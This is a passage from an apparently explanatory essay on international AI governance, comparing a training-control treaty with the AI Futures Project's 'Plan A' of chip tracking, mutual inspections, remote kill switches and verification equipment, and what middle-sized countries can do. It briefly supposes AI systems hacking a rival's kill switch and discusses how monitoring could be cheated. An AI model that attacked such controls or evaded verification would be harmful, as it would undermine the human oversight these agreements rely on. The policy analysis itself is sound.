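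They also acknowledge that the controls could help an authoritarian government, but reply that the present race is worse because it may leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a fair answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would worry mainly about the surveillance.

Timing may be the treaty's most serious weakness. It controls training but not the use of existing models, which is safe only if none of those models is dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that if developers had already built AI that could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use too, with much more intrusive inspections. METR's doubts about Anthropic's models suggest that this point may not be far off. The longer governments wait, the less adequate a treaty that controls only training becomes. The treaty also lacks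 political support, as Scher and colleagues accept, and they propose reaching the full version in stages that begin with transparency. The American bill to ban superintelligence would apply only in the United States.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which published the warning *AI 2027*, prefers a slow approach to superintelligence over a halt. Its July 2026 proposal, *AI 2040*, is a fictional history in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The proposal is called "Plan A" because it is what the group recommends, not what it expects.

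In Plan A, companies publish all their AI research, which prevents anyone from hiding a dangerous discovery and lets dozens of firms catch up with the leaders. The two governments move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may visit. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in buildings too large to hide easily. Each country regulates its own companies while the others check that it does. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add at most 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

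To enforce the deal, each side can destroy the computers the other has added since signing if the deal collapses. One method is a remote kill switch that the rival holds. Another is to put new data centres where the rival can reach them without attacking the owner's territory. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the United States building in Mongolia, next to China, and China building in Canada. In the payoff table, this removes the reward for cheating. A country that races alone but gains no lead scores −12 instead of +3, which is worse than the −2 it gets by holding back.

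The threat works only if both governments believe it. Hackers, including AI systems, could also target a kill switch held by a rival, and a false alarm could set off the destruction the deal was meant to avoid. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host buildings that a great power might bomb.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding in the scenario. A commenter on its blog objected that China might gain by signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal would still slow America down. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. Publishing all research also helps cheaters, who can copy everyone else's ideas and would be short only of computing power. Scher and colleagues would suppress the research that the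 AI Futures Project would publish, and there is little evidence yet on which approach is safer.

Plan A is most vulnerable in its inspections. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential verification systems do not exist and some of the core work has not started. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Better equipment reduces the need for trust, but each side would still have to trust the inspectors, whoever settles disputes and the other side's first declaration of its chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* addresses part of the problem with a design that records a data centre's network traffic and examines it on isolated computers, so that neither country has to trust the other's chips.

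### What a middle-sized country can do alone

A country such as Canada or Australia cannot make the United States and China sign any of these agreements, but it can still build the emergency capabilities that any serious plan needs. The incident channel is only for the US and Chinese governments, so other countries would need their own arrangements with both.

Smaller countries can also write the first draft of an international agreement. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius, neither of them a large producer of refrigerants, made the first formal proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol, seven years before the Kigali Amendment was adopted. A few diplomats and lawyers could draft a similar proposal for the joint investigation of AI incidents. The great powers would find it harder to dismiss than a ban, since they would have to give up very little.

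Verification is another useful speciality. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list that seems to be meant for the United States, includes faster work on technology that lets countries that distrust each other check whether an agreement is being kept. A middle-sized country could fund some of that work and offer one of its own data centres as a test site, where American and Chinese engineers could try to cheat the equipment before either government relied on it. This would be worth doing even if no treaty followed for years, because leaders have a reason to refuse a treaty if there are no working inspection tools.

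A few countries have direct influence over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones, so the Netherlands could restrict new production by withholding export licences. It would face heavy pressure from both the United States and China if it did so alone, and chips already in data centres would keep running.
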